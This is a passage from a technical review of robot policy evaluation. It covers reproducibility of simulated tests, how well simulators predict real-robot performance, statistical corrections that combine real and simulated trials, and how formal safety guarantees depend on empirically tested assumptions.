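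The stopping rule is meant to limit each estimate's error, so it doesn't ensure that two testers agree. One estimate can be 3% too high and the other 3% too low, and both are still within the limit. Even if each tester has a 95% chance of meeting the limit, both meet it only about 90% of the time. The rule can also end a test too early. A tester who hasn't yet seen a crash with a large weight will underestimate how much the scores vary, and the interval will be too narrow.

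### Rounding so that two testers agree

Weng and colleagues make the results match by rounding them, as they did in the humanoid's positioning test. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. The first tester chooses an error limit γ, an acceptable probability c of exceeding it, and an acceptable probability β that two testers report different results.
2. The tester calculates a cell width, α = 2γ[(1 − c) − √((1 − c)² − (1 − β))]/(1 − c).
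3. The tester divides the range of possible results into cells of this width and gives the second tester the same grid.
4. Each tester runs tests until a statistical bound on the error falls below γ. The bound depends on the variance of the scores so far and on R, the largest weighted score that one test could give.
5. Each tester reports the midpoint of the cell that contains the estimate.

For NADE, setting γ = 3 × 10⁻⁹, c = 0.01 and β = 0.1 gives cells about 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ wide. Rounding can add an error of half a cell, which raises the total error limit to about 5.1 × 10⁻⁹, or 3% of the risk. In 95 of 100 pairs, both runs reported exactly the same value.

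Wider cells make agreement more likely but the result less accurate. At the extreme, an algorithm that ignores the tests and always reports the middle of the range is perfectly repeatable but useless. If the raw estimates are roughly normal with standard error s and the grid is placed at random, two testers' estimates fall in different cells with probability of about 1.13s/α, where α is the cell width. 90% agreement therefore requires cells about 11 standard errors wide. Halving the cell width without losing agreement takes four times as many tests. When the testers do disagree, their reports differ by at least one cell width, however close the raw estimates were.

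Weng and colleagues overstate the guarantee when they say that any grid works if both testers use it. If the true value lies exactly on a boundary between cells, the testers will disagree about half the time, no matter how many tests they run. The proof assumes a randomly placed grid, and even then it overstates the agreement. If the estimates were spread evenly within γ of the true value, two would share a cell at most two-thirds of the time for any cell width the formula allows. The agreement in the experiment was much higher, presumably because the real estimates were much closer together than γ requires.

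The savings in tests are doubtful too. Weng and colleagues report that their longest run needed about 600 times fewer tests than the longest original NADE run, and about 80 times fewer than the average one. Their formula for the error bound contains R² where the inequality it is based on contains R. With their setting of R = 0.0001, squaring makes that term 10,000 times smaller. Without the square, the bound requires more than 400,000 tests, while their comparison with an older bound suggests that they ran fewer than 3,000. They observed no weighted score above 3.4 × 10⁻⁷, and using that value for R would reduce the minimum to about 1,400 tests. But that value is not a safe limit, because a rare crash that nobody has seen yet could score higher.

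### Records for rerunning a campaign

A second tester needs to know exactly what the first one ran. *Replicable Simulation-Based Robot Validation through Provenance* (Ortega, Wiest and colleagues, 2026) proposes that testing software record this automatically as provenance, a machine-readable account of which inputs, programs and people produced each file. The format follows PROV, a general standard that links entities (such as a map or a log), activities (such as a test run) and agents (such as a person or a program).

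They added these records to a set of simulated tests in which a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot 4, drives to a target position. The software generates each test from a floor plan, a description of the task, and a file that specifies how to vary the start, the goal, the obstacles and the sensor noise. The links between these files let a reader trace a failed run back to the exact map and settings that produced it.

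Some of the necessary information is hard to capture. Default settings may not appear in any file, and some programs don't let developers change how they write their output. Robotics also has few standard terms for such records, so Ortega and colleagues had to invent some. A complete record lets a second team rule out a different map or software version as the reason for a different result, though it won't make a flaky simulator repeatable. Given Chance and colleagues' findings, the record should also include the load on the computer.

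### Whether a deterministic simulator would be enough

One could object that engineers should make the simulator deterministic, so that every test gives the same answer and these methods, such as reruns and rounding, aren't needed. For debugging, this is largely right, as long as the system under test is deterministic too. It is much easier to tell whether a repair worked if the failure occurred every time before the repair.

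A deterministic simulator makes a test repeatable, but it doesn't ensure that the result is representative. In the motorway example, the simulator would always produce the severe crash or always produce the milder collision, and which one could depend on an arbitrary detail of how the software sets up the scene. If small, realistic differences in the other car's timing lead to a severe crash in 30% of cases, repeating a single deterministic test will still give a severe-crash rate of either 0% or 100%.

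It is better to keep the simulator deterministic and vary the conditions on purpose. A tester could draw the other car's timing from 100 random seeds and report the share of runs that end in a severe crash. Anyone could replay each run exactly from its seed, and the full set would show how much the outcome depends on timing. The tester has to base the range of timings on observations of real traffic, because the seeds only select values within that range. Varying the seed also would not expose an error in the simulator. For example, if the simulated road has too much grip, the car will stop too soon in all 100 runs.

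## How well simulation predicts performance on a real robot

To detect an error in the simulator, such as a road with too much grip, somebody has to drive a real car or run a real robot arm and compare the results with the simulation.

Comparing simulated and real results can show whether the simulator gives the right success rate, whether it ranks competing policies correctly, and whether a policy fails in the same situations and for the same reasons as on the real robot. A simulator that is accurate in one of these ways may not be accurate in the others. Suppose a policy for picking up a cup succeeds 80% of the time both in simulation and on the real robot, but fails by missing the cup in simulation and by hitting the shelf in reality. The simulator predicts the success rate correctly, but an engineer who relied on the simulated failures would fix the wrong problem.

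### Where the gap comes from

The sim-to-real gap has several physical causes, of which contact is probably the hardest to fix. Simulators usually treat solid objects as perfectly rigid and replace their shapes with convex pieces to speed up collision checks. A convex piece has no hollows, so a coarse approximation may fill in the hole in a mug's handle. An error of a millimetre hardly matters when the arm lifts a cup by its sides, but it can stop a plug from entering a socket. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives inserting a charger into a socket as an example of what current simulators model badly.

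Whether a grasp holds depends on friction. Two fingers that each press with force N can hold an object of weight W if 2μN ≥ W, where μ is the coefficient of friction. A 300-gram cup weighs about 2.9 newtons. If each finger presses with 4 newtons, friction can support 4 newtons when μ is 0.5, which is enough to hold the cup, but only 2.4 newtons when μ is 0.3, so the cup slips. Developers rarely measure μ for every object. Jangir and colleagues use a general AI model to estimate each object's physical properties, including μ.

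Delay matters because the world keeps moving while the robot computes. If the motor responds to a camera image 50 milliseconds after it was taken, a hand moving at half a metre per second will be 2.5 cm from where the image shows it. A simulator that pauses the simulated world while the policy computes leaves out this error.

Rendered images have different textures, shadows and camera noise from real ones, and a policy trained on real images may misjudge where a rendered cup is. Wear is harder to model because it changes over time. Gripper pads become smoother, joints loosen and calibration drifts, so a simulator that matched the robot in March may no longer match it in June.

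Simulation can also underestimate how well a policy performs on a real robot. One policy that Badithela and colleagues tested averaged 0.25 out of 1 on the real arm and 0.19 in simulation.

### Measuring agreement, and a misleading 0.96

Most researchers run several policies in both places and compare the two lists of success rates. Let Sᵢ be the success rate of policy i in simulation and Rᵢ its rate on the real robot, with averages S̄ and R̄. The Pearson correlation is

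r = Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √[Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)² · Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)²].

The Pearson correlation is 1 if the pairs lie on a rising straight line, about 0 if there is no linear relation, and −1 if they lie on a falling line. The Spearman rank correlation applies the same formula to the policies' ranks. If there are no ties among n policies and dᵢ is the difference between policy i's two ranks, it simplifies to 1 − 6Σdᵢ²/(n(n² − 1)).

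Li and colleagues (2024), who built the robot simulator SIMPLER, proposed a third measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, it takes the costliest ordering mistake that involves that policy and then averages over the policies:

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · vᵢⱼ,

where vᵢⱼ is 1 if simulation and reality put i and j in opposite orders, and 0 otherwise. Lower is better, and swapping two policies that perform almost equally well on the real robot costs almost nothing.

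Suppose a laboratory tests four cup policies:

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% |
| B | 80% | 70% |
| C | 30% | 30% |
| D | 20% | 20% |

The Pearson correlation is 0.96, the Spearman correlation 0.80 and the MMRV 0.05. A laboratory that trusted the simulator would still install B, which performs 10 percentage points worse than A on the real robot, even though all three values look good. The high Pearson value comes almost entirely from the gap between the two good policies and the two bad ones, and the correlation for A and B alone is −1.

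A simulator can also score perfectly on all three measures and still give the wrong success rates. If it gave half the real rate for every policy, both correlations would be 1 and the MMRV would be 0. The measures also don't show whether the failures in simulation match those on the real robot.

### What the comparisons found

Kadian and colleagues (2020) tested policies for navigating rooms on a real robot and in a simulator that had been used for a public competition. The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18. Simulated robots slid along walls when they hit them, and the policies had learned to use this as a shortcut, which doesn't work with real walls. Adjusting the simulator's settings raised the correlation to 0.84.

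Recent results for robot arms vary just as widely. The best come from Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoSpaces*, a collection of over 230,000 simulated indoor scenes. They compared simulated success at picking up objects with real results from 752 picking tasks in RoboArena, where evaluators at several universities choose their own scenes. The Pearson correlation was 0.96 and the Spearman correlation 0.98. Correlations for opening and closing furniture were also positive but much less certain, because there were fewer real trials.

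Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment*. Their software, PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5, uses video to estimate a robot's progress on its task at each moment. They applied it to nine policies that appear on both the simulated and the real-robot leaderboards of the RoboDojo benchmark. The rank correlation between the two leaderboards ranged from 0.18, for the furthest progress a policy made in a trial, to 0.58, for success rate.

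*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators. The team built nine matching tabletop tasks in simulation and on a real arm, then tested five vision-language-action policies under four kinds of change: the scene's appearance, the objects' layout, the wording of the instruction, and unfamiliar objects. They ran 11,800 simulated trials and 1,115 real ones. The simulators differed widely in how well their results correlated with the real ones, and the best, REALM, had an average Spearman correlation of 0.70.

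Two other groups first built simulated copies of their real test scenes. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) generates such copies automatically from a video. *H2RBench* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that teach robots from videos of people.

| Comparison | Pearson | Spearman | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, picking | 0.96 | 0.98 | not reported |
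| Ranawaka and colleagues, 5 types of policy, average over 7 tasks | 0.91 | not reported | 0.018 |
| Xiao and colleagues, 4 methods on 4 tasks, pooled | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| REALM, 5 policies, average over 4 kinds of change | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena, same policies and changes | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER, same policies, 3 kinds of change | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.128 |
| Liu and colleagues, 9 policies, success rate | not reported | 0.58 | not reported |
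| Liu and colleagues, 9 policies, furthest progress | not reported | 0.18 | not reported |

The comparison of REALM, VLA-Arena and SIMPLER also covered failures. It scored the kinds of change for each policy from 0 (least damaging) to 1 (most damaging), then averaged the scores over the policies. On the real arm, unfamiliar objects were the most damaging (1.00), followed by layout (0.68), wording (0.24) and appearance (0.01). REALM produced the same order. In VLA-Arena, a new layout did the most damage and unfamiliar objects scored only 0.30, so an engineer using it would have worked on the wrong weakness.

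The simulators that ranked policies better also had more realistic patterns of failure, but with only three simulators this could easily be chance. The scaling also hides how much a policy's success rate drops. A policy that falls from 60% to 58% under the worst change gets the same 0 and 1 as one that falls from 60% to 5%. Unfamiliar objects cause the most failures, but the arm may not fail on the same objects in simulation as it does in reality.

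### Why the figures disagree

The tasks explain part of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues count a pick as successful if the arm lifts the object by 1 cm, which requires a firm grasp but no precise alignment. Liu and colleagues compared progress on six tasks that RoboDojo includes both in simulation and on real robots. Policies made much less progress on the real robots than in simulation when hanging mugs or inserting tubes. The drop was smaller for stacking bowls and sweeping blocks, and on average the policies did slightly better in reality at filling a pen holder. These results fit the idea that contact is the hardest thing to simulate.

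However, recalculating the rank correlations of 0.18 to 0.58 from the published scores shows that they compare the full leaderboards, whose tasks mostly differ, and not just those six tasks. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the choice of tasks rather than the simulator.

The real leaderboard is also too noisy to rank most of these policies, so even a perfect simulator couldn't have reliably matched its order. Eight of the nine policies succeeded in less than 5% of real trials. Most of the percentages correspond to about 170 trials, so InternVLA-A1, in second place, had roughly eight successes, and π0, tied for sixth, had three. If two policies were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least that large about a fifth of the time.

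Correlations computed from few policies are erratic. VLA-Arena's ranking of the five policies was identical to the real-robot ranking when the wording changed, a Spearman correlation of 1.0, but the correlation was 0.0 when the scene's appearance changed. A random ranking of five policies would reach a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

Jangir and colleagues had even less real-world evidence. They compared six policies in simulated scenes, using 8,749 preference judgments from people who watched pairs of videos. Their check against reality used three policies and one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two policies succeeded both in simulation and in the real world, and one failed in both. If one of three policies fails in each setting, it will be the same one a third of the time by chance. They say that a proper check would be very difficult and that they want to replace real-world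 testing, but wanting to replace it makes the check more necessary.

Pooling different tasks raises the correlation between simulated and real success rates. Xiao and colleagues tested four methods on four tasks, which gave 16 pairs of rates. In simulation, the methods averaged 65% at placing a mug on a plate, 56% at stacking bowls, and 13% on each of the other two tasks. Differences between tasks account for about 73% of the variation among the 16 simulated rates. If the real rates vary in the same way, a simulator that reflected only how hard each task is, and gave every method the same success rate on a given task, would still have a Pearson correlation of √0.73, or about 0.85. The reported 0.89 is therefore only weak evidence that the simulator can be used to choose between methods.

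Xiao and colleagues also trained separate policies for simulation and for the real arm. They were testing whether a training method does equally well in both, which is reasonable for their benchmark but differs from testing whether one finished policy behaves the same way in both.

Developers can also adjust the simulator or the policies to suit the test. Xiao and colleagues changed the friction of some objects and of the gripper's fingertips, mainly to make grasps more stable. The team that tested REALM instead briefly fine-tuned the policies on demonstrations recorded in the simulator. Simulated results then matched real ones better, as the average Spearman correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.875 and the MMRV fell from 0.030 to 0.015. However, some policies became worse at some tasks.

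This is probably because policies trained on real images have trouble with rendered ones, some more than others. A little training in the simulator reduces this handicap, so the scores better reflect ability, but too much seems to do harm. Ten demonstrations per task gave the best agreement. With twenty, the pattern of failures matched reality less well than with no simulator training, perhaps because the policies had memorised the simulated tasks and no longer reacted to changes in the instruction.

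PolaRiS, an earlier system that copies real scenes, also depends on such training. When Ranawaka and colleagues tested it on policies that had not trained in the simulator, its Pearson correlation was more than 0.59 below SimFoundry's 0.911, or at most about 0.32. Kim and colleagues, however, say PolaRiS has shown a strong correlation with reality.

Adjustment can't explain everything, because Kim and colleagues neither copied the RoboArena scenes nor trained the policies on their own scenes. But their simulated results still depend on how instructions are worded. When they used words common in the training data, π0 came within one percentage point of its successor π0.5. With other wording, the gap was 14 points. A simulated ranking can hold on the real robot only if people give it instructions in similar words.

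### Simulators learned from video

Building a physics simulation of each new scene takes time. A learned video simulator, often called a world model, is a neural network trained on recordings of robots. It takes the current image and the policy's next action and generates the image that should follow. The policy responds to that image with another action, and the cycle continues until the trial ends. The user can set up a new scene with a photograph or written description, without specifying shapes, masses or friction.

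Badithela and colleagues find this alternative attractive but warn that such networks hallucinate and that accurate physics remains a major challenge. For example, the network might show a cup rising with the gripper even though the fingers closed beside it, so a failed grasp would be counted as a success. This error is especially likely if most of the training videos show successful grasps. Each generated image is also the starting point for the next, so errors can accumulate over a trial.

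A video model also has no internal record of the cup's position for a checker to read, so a person or another AI model has to judge the video. The judge's mistakes add to the simulator's. The robot company 1X has reported that its video model's results correlate well with real ones. Badithela and colleagues still list a paired comparison, with the same starting conditions in the video model and on the robot, as future work.

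### Adding a few real trials to many simulated ones

An inaccurate simulator can still be useful if someone measures its error. SureSim, a method from Badithela and colleagues, measures this error with paired trials, in which the same policy attempts the same task from the same starting position in simulation and on the real robot. The method then uses the average difference within the pairs to correct the average result of a much larger set of simulated trials.

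Let Yᵢ be the real score in pair i and fᵢ the simulated score, both between 0 and 1. With n pairs and N further simulated trials, the simplest version of the estimate is

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ(Yᵢ − fᵢ) + (1/N) Σ fⱼ,

where the second sum covers the further trials. Suppose the cup policy succeeds in 40 of 50 real trials and in 35 of the 50 matching simulated ones. The simulator is then 10 points too pessimistic. If the policy succeeds in 72% of 1,000 further simulated trials, the corrected estimate is 82%.

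The estimate is right on average even if the simulator is badly biased, because the bias appears in both terms and cancels. SureSim calculates a confidence interval that remains valid for small numbers of trials and doesn't assume a particular distribution of scores.

Whether the simulator helps depends on the variance. Real trials alone give an average with variance σ_Y²/n. The corrected estimate has variance

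σ²_(Y−f)/n + σ_f²/N.

The second term vanishes as the laboratory adds simulated trials, but the first doesn't, because it depends on the number of pairs. The simulator therefore helps only if the differences Y − f vary less than the real scores do. Since

σ²_(Y−f) = σ_Y² + σ_f² − 2rσ_Yσ_f,

this requires r > σ_f/(2σ_Y). If simulated and real scores vary equally, the correlation within the pairs has to exceed 0.5. At a correlation of zero, the correction adds the simulator's own variation to that of the real trials and makes the estimate worse.

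This r measures whether a single policy does well on the same objects, from the same positions, in simulation and on the real robot. That makes it a much closer test of whether the failures match than the correlations in the table of comparisons, which measure whether good policies score well in both.

Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a Franka arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and on a simulated copy of the bench. They ran two policies. The first was a diffusion policy, a network that produces actions by gradually refining random noise. They had trained it only to put a tomato on a plate. The second was π0, fine-tuned on seven objects. A score of 1 meant complete success, and partial progress earned less. All three tests used 60 pairs.

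| Test | Correlation within pairs | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, without the hardest position | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

Badithela and colleagues ran the third test with the same simulator and policy as the second, except that they left out the hardest starting position. From the other three, π0 almost always did well, averaging 0.98 on the real arm and 0.93 in simulation. These averages were close, but the simulator couldn't predict the few remaining failures, so it added no useful information. A single correlation can't describe a simulator in general, because its value also depends on how varied the tests are.

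If the policy uses random numbers, the real and simulated runs in a pair need the same seed. A single simulated run can also succeed or fail by luck, so Badithela and colleagues ran 20 simulated trials from slightly shifted positions for each real starting position and averaged the results. For the diffusion policy, each pair combined five real trials with 100 simulated ones, so 60 pairs required 300 real trials.

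Running more simulated trials eventually stops helping. Badithela and colleagues increased the number of further simulated trials to 50,000, but the interval stopped shrinking noticeably after about 5,000 because the uncertainty in the correction remained. Only more pairs or a better simulator could have reduced that uncertainty.

The guarantee also requires the paired and the further trials to come from the same population of situations, which wasn't quite true in the experiments. The further trials used simulated objects from a digital library, which Badithela and colleagues had filtered to resemble the real ones. In the second test, π0 averaged 0.82 in simulation on the copies of the real objects but 0.77 on the library objects, which suggests that the library objects were harder. The formula then gives a corrected estimate of about 0.78, although the real average was 0.825. The confidence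 interval doesn't account for this kind of error. A laboratory could avoid it by drawing both sets at random from one collection of objects, but Badithela and colleagues note that no large collection of real objects with matching digital copies exists yet.

### Checking a simulator against noisy trials

Laboratories usually have few real trials to check a simulator against. *WorldComposer* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used 100 trials per configuration in simulation but only 20 on the real robot. In the comparison of REALM, VLA-Arena and SIMPLER, each policy's real success rate under one kind of change comes from about 45 trials, five for each of nine tasks. If the true rate is 50%, the measured rate has a standard error of 7 percentage points. If the policies' true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, even a perfect simulator would be expected to have a correlation of only about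 0.8 with the measured real rates.

A low correlation may thus come from the real trials and not from the simulator. A high one is also suspect if developers adjusted the simulator to match the same trials, since they may have fitted it partly to noise. The choice of ten demonstrations per task has this problem because it was based on the real results that the simulator was supposed to predict. Developers can avoid this by setting some real trials aside and comparing the simulator with them only after all adjustments are finished.

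Even a careful comparison of simulated and real performance covers only the policies tested. A new policy may exploit a simulator error that earlier ones did not, as Kadian and colleagues' navigation policies did with the simulator's handling of walls. Policies trained in the simulator are the most likely to find such errors. SureSim handles this problem better than a published correlation because it measures the simulator's error separately for each policy and includes the uncertainty in the result.

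## How a formal guarantee depends on experiments

A formal proof, like a simulation, is about a model of the robot, so someone has to check that the model matches the real robot. For example, the earlier proof that the cup-placing arm never hits the shelf's back panel depends on a measured limit on the sensor's error.

### From the model to the machine

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) sets out how a proof about a model can support a claim about a real system. It studies cyber-physical systems, machines in which software senses and acts on the physical world, and describes each case by the real system w, its environment e, the model m, and the design material x, such as training data or calibration records.

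An abstract guarantee, Ĝ, is a property of the model and the design material. An operational guarantee, G, is a falsifiable claim about the real system in its environment. A single collision would falsify the claim that the gripper never hits the panel. An assumption, A, is a condition that can connect all four things, and it must be falsifiable too. "The environment behaves reasonably" does not qualify, because no observation could contradict it. The three are related by

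(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (w, e, m, x ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G),

where ⊨ means "satisfies", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". If the model has the property and the assumptions are true, the real system has the corresponding property.

For the cup robot, the model m is an arm that moves at most s between readings, has a sensor error of at most ε, and advances only when the reading exceeds a threshold T. By the same steps as in the earlier proof, the gripper never hits the panel if

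T ≥ ε + s.

With T = 3 cm, s = 2 cm and ε = 1 cm, the condition holds with equality, so the abstract guarantee holds. In the real system, the arm is w, the lighting and the panel's surface belong to e, and the sensor measurements are x. Applying the guarantee to this system assumes that the sensor errs by at most 1 cm in these surroundings, that the arm moves at most 2 cm between readings and only when the rule allows it, and that the arm starts clear of the panel. If the sensor can err by 2 cm, the threshold T must be at least 4 cm.

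Li and colleagues call an assumption a necessary condition, but their formula only makes the assumptions sufficient. A sensor with errors of 2 cm might never overestimate the distance at a critical moment. The gripper would then never hit the panel, and the operational guarantee would be true even though the proof did not establish it.

### The argument in four premises

The formula suggests an argument that unstable experiments weaken formal guarantees:

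1. A proof about a model supports a claim about the real system only if its assumptions are true.
2. For learned systems, many of these assumptions are empirical. They concern the accuracy of the model, the error rate of perception, or the match between test conditions and use.
3. An empirical assumption is only as good as the experiments behind it, and those are only good if their results recur.
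4. For many such experiments, nobody has shown that the results recur.

If all four are true, an operational guarantee is no firmer than the experiments behind its assumptions, however rigorous the proof.

### The old dispute over verified programs

Computer scientists argued about the role of assumptions in verification long before anyone tried to verify a learned robot. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) objected to program verification mainly because nobody would read the proofs. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read its proof, restate it and use it. A program of 300 lines might need a verification of 20,000 lines, which no colleague would want to hear about. They also pointed out that requirements are informal, so the step from a requirement to a formal program must be informal too.

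De Millo and colleagues doubted that anyone could automate the verification of real systems, but this prediction has held up poorly. Luckcuck (2020), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, describes highly automated tools and cites many successful industrial projects. Leslie Lamport, who replied to the 1979 paper in a *Letter to the Editor*, later complained that the paper had compared sensible engineering without verification to a view of verification held only by its most naive supporters. The objection about informal requirements still stands, though, because no tool can check a specification against requirements that nobody has written down.

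*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) raises the objection that matters most for robots, which is that software can meet its specification and still fail in the world. On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large missile attack because its radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon, which the designers had not foreseen. A proof that the software met its specification would probably not have helped, because engineers write both in terms of the same model, and this model omitted the moon. Smith therefore proposed calling such a result "relative consistency" instead of correctness.

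In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that deduction can verify an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but not a program, which makes a physical machine do something. Ten computer scientists replied in *Editorial Process Verification* (1989) that he was attacking a straw man, because verification researchers did not promise absolute certainty about hardware. Fetzer answered that some leading figures had promised it. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but does not apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which applies to them but is not conclusive.

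The logician Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), thought that much of the quarrel came from confusing a model with the thing it models. In applied mathematics, a conclusion holds if the model fits, and usually only experiments can provide evidence that it does. Some of Fetzer's critics had replied that a physical logic gate differs too little from its mathematical description to matter. Barwise agreed that models of computers are good, but considered models of their users and surroundings far less reliable. For a robot, the model of its processor may be excellent while the model of what its camera will see is poor.

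By this point the two sides hardly disagreed about the first premise. Nancy Leveson, who had signed the letter against Fetzer, later wrote in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent. She may not have changed her mind, because the letter had not claimed that verification could show more.

The claim that nobody can verify a running program has a counterexample. In *Fetzer*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) points out that every program satisfies a specification that is logically equivalent to "true". Verifying a program against such a specification requires no assumption about hardware, but the specification rules nothing out. The first premise therefore holds for any property that constrains what a machine does in the world.

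The formula works only if the list of assumptions is complete. Smith imagines a contract for a refrigerator that must stay between 3 and 6 °C. A customer could unplug the refrigerator, or put a running toaster inside, and complain that it does not meet the specification. The cup robot's list has a similar gap because it leaves out the assumption that nobody pushes the shelf towards the arm. Unnoticed assumptions are more dangerous than doubtful ones because nobody will test them.

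### Which assumptions researchers state

To find out what researchers assume in practice, Li and colleagues read 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024. Of these, 43 were about verification, 36 about control, and 25 about runtime assurance, which means checking or correcting a system while it operates. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. Each assumption could receive several labels, for a total of 637.

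| Category of assumption | What it covers | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | the form and accuracy of the model, properties of neural networks | 53.8% |
| External constraints | surroundings, people, faults, outside tools such as simulators | 19.0% |
| Physical | dynamics, motor limits, starting state, timing | 18.7% |
| Interface and estimation | sensing and perception | 8.5% |

The form of the model accounted for 35.5% of the labels and its accuracy for another 14.3%. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, yet perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the support for safety than for performance, even though a missed obstacle is an obvious cause of accidents. Explicit assumptions about neural networks were rare. Most papers that used a network treated it as another part of the model, for example as a smooth function, without stating what the network had to satisfy.

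These figures only partly support the premise that many assumptions are empirical, because the survey did not sort assumptions by whether they were empirical. Assumptions about the model's accuracy, the surroundings, and sensing and perception clearly are, and they account for about 30% of the labels. Assumptions about the model's form are harder to classify. Treating an arm as rigid is a choice, but it is also a claim that the real arm hardly bends. Li and colleagues warn that the broad model-form label may include some assumptions about sensing or networks, and that authors may have omitted other assumptions because of page limits. The survey also covers systems without any learned parts.

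When a robot's perception is learned, a formal guarantee about the robot depends on experiments because the perception error has to be measured. Suppose a robot that places cups uses a camera and a neural network to estimate its distance from a panel. A proof that the robot won't hit the panel assumes that the estimate is never off by more than 1 cm. This limit can't be derived from the network's design, so the laboratory tests 1,000 images and finds no larger error. The 95% upper limit on the rate of larger errors is then about 0.3% of images. If placing a cup takes 50 images and the errors are independent, up to 14% of placements could include one. Few of these would cause a collision, because the network would have to overestimate the distance when the gripper was already close. But the test can't show that larger errors never happen, which is what the proof assumes.

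The calculation also assumes that the test images resemble the ones the robot will see. Li and colleagues cite this absence of distribution shift as an example of an assumption linking the real system, its environment, the model and the data. Conformal prediction, for example, uses errors on past data to put a range around each new prediction. The range contains the true value as often as promised only if new data come from the same distribution as the past data. If a laboratory calibrates the camera only in daylight, the guarantee does not cover images taken in the evening. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) states more generally that differences between simulation and reality, or between environments, can break formal guarantees.

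Engineers can establish some assumptions about a network without experiments. For example, they can use its weights to calculate a limit on how sharply its output changes with its input, although the network that runs may compute slightly different numbers from the one in the proof.

### Two guarantees that nobody can rank

Unstated assumptions also make it impossible to compare guarantees. Suppose the maker of one arm has proved that it never hits the panel, and the maker of another has shown that theirs does so in at most one placement in 1,000. The first sounds safer. But its proof covers only placements in which the assumptions hold, so what follows for the real arm is

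P(collision) ≤ P(an assumption fails).

If the first arm's sensor exceeds its error limit in 5% of placements, the proof allows a collision rate of up to 5%, which is 50 times the second arm's collision limit. If the sensor exceeds its error limit in one placement in 100,000, the first arm has the better guarantee. A buyer who doesn't know what the proof assumes about the sensor can't tell which case applies.

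Adding an assumption makes a theorem weaker, as the newsletter Computer Things points out. Programmers can prove that if a sorting program returns, the list is sorted, but they can't prove that it always returns a sorted list, because the computer could stop before the program finishes. If two theorems have the same conclusion and one needs only some of the other's assumptions, it is at least as strong. If each needs an assumption the other doesn't, their ranking depends on which assumptions hold where the robot works. Li and colleagues describe this problem for starting states, where two methods that both count as "robust" may cover ranges that do not overlap.

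A user can check a well-stated assumption. Li and colleagues praise a paper by Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay that allows for missing sensor readings. Its safety guarantee can require, for example, that at most k of any m consecutive readings are missing. With k = 2 and m = 10, the owner of the cup robot could check this from an ordinary log.

For uncertain quantities, Li and colleagues recommend the form

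Pr_D[ Pr_Ω[guarantee holds] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the collection of data at the design stage and Ω is what happens by chance during use. With α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of repeated data collections would lead to a guarantee that holds in at least 99% of runs. The number δ is thus a claim about repeatability, but only for new data from the same source. A laboratory with different lighting collects data from another source, and δ does not cover the difference.

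### Whether the measurements have to recur

The third premise is too strong as stated, because a proof often needs only a limit on a quantity, and the same limit can hold across experiments even when the measured value changes. If the largest sensor error is 0.6 cm in one laboratory and 0.9 cm in another, the second is 50% larger, but both are consistent with a limit of 1 cm.

An engineer can go further and assume a limit much larger than any error measured so far. A limit of 5 cm would also cover a laboratory that measured an error of 2 cm, but it makes the robot less useful. The threshold has to rise to 7 cm, and because the sensor may now read 5 cm too low, the arm might stop as far as 12 cm from the panel. With the 1 cm limit, it would stop no more than 4 cm away.

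For learned perception, there may be no useful limit on the error. A network that mistakes a reflection for the panel could be wrong by half a metre. A fixed limit also doesn't show how likely the error is to exceed it, as Li and colleagues note. Worst-case limits reduce the dependence on exact measurements, but each is still a claim about the world that may be false.

Engineers can also check assumptions while the robot runs. Suppose the cup robot has two distance sensors. If their readings differ by more than 2 cm, at least one is wrong by more than 1 cm, and the arm can stop. This check can miss errors in the same direction, such as when a glossy panel distorts both readings. If an assumption fails in 1% of runs and the check catches 90% of these failures in time, only 0.1% of runs remain unprotected, but the 90% figure comes from another experiment.

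Experiments with injected faults may be easier to repeat, because the team causes the failures on purpose. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a robot arm for capturing space debris, for which researchers wrote 20 requirements and built monitors that check requirements during operation. The monitors detected faults that the team had injected. Because the team had thought of these faults in advance, the result is weaker evidence that the monitors would detect unforeseen ones. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of cars whose driving is largely learned, predicts that practical systems will need monitors or other limits on the planner, partly because the public evidence for their safety is mostly benchmark results.

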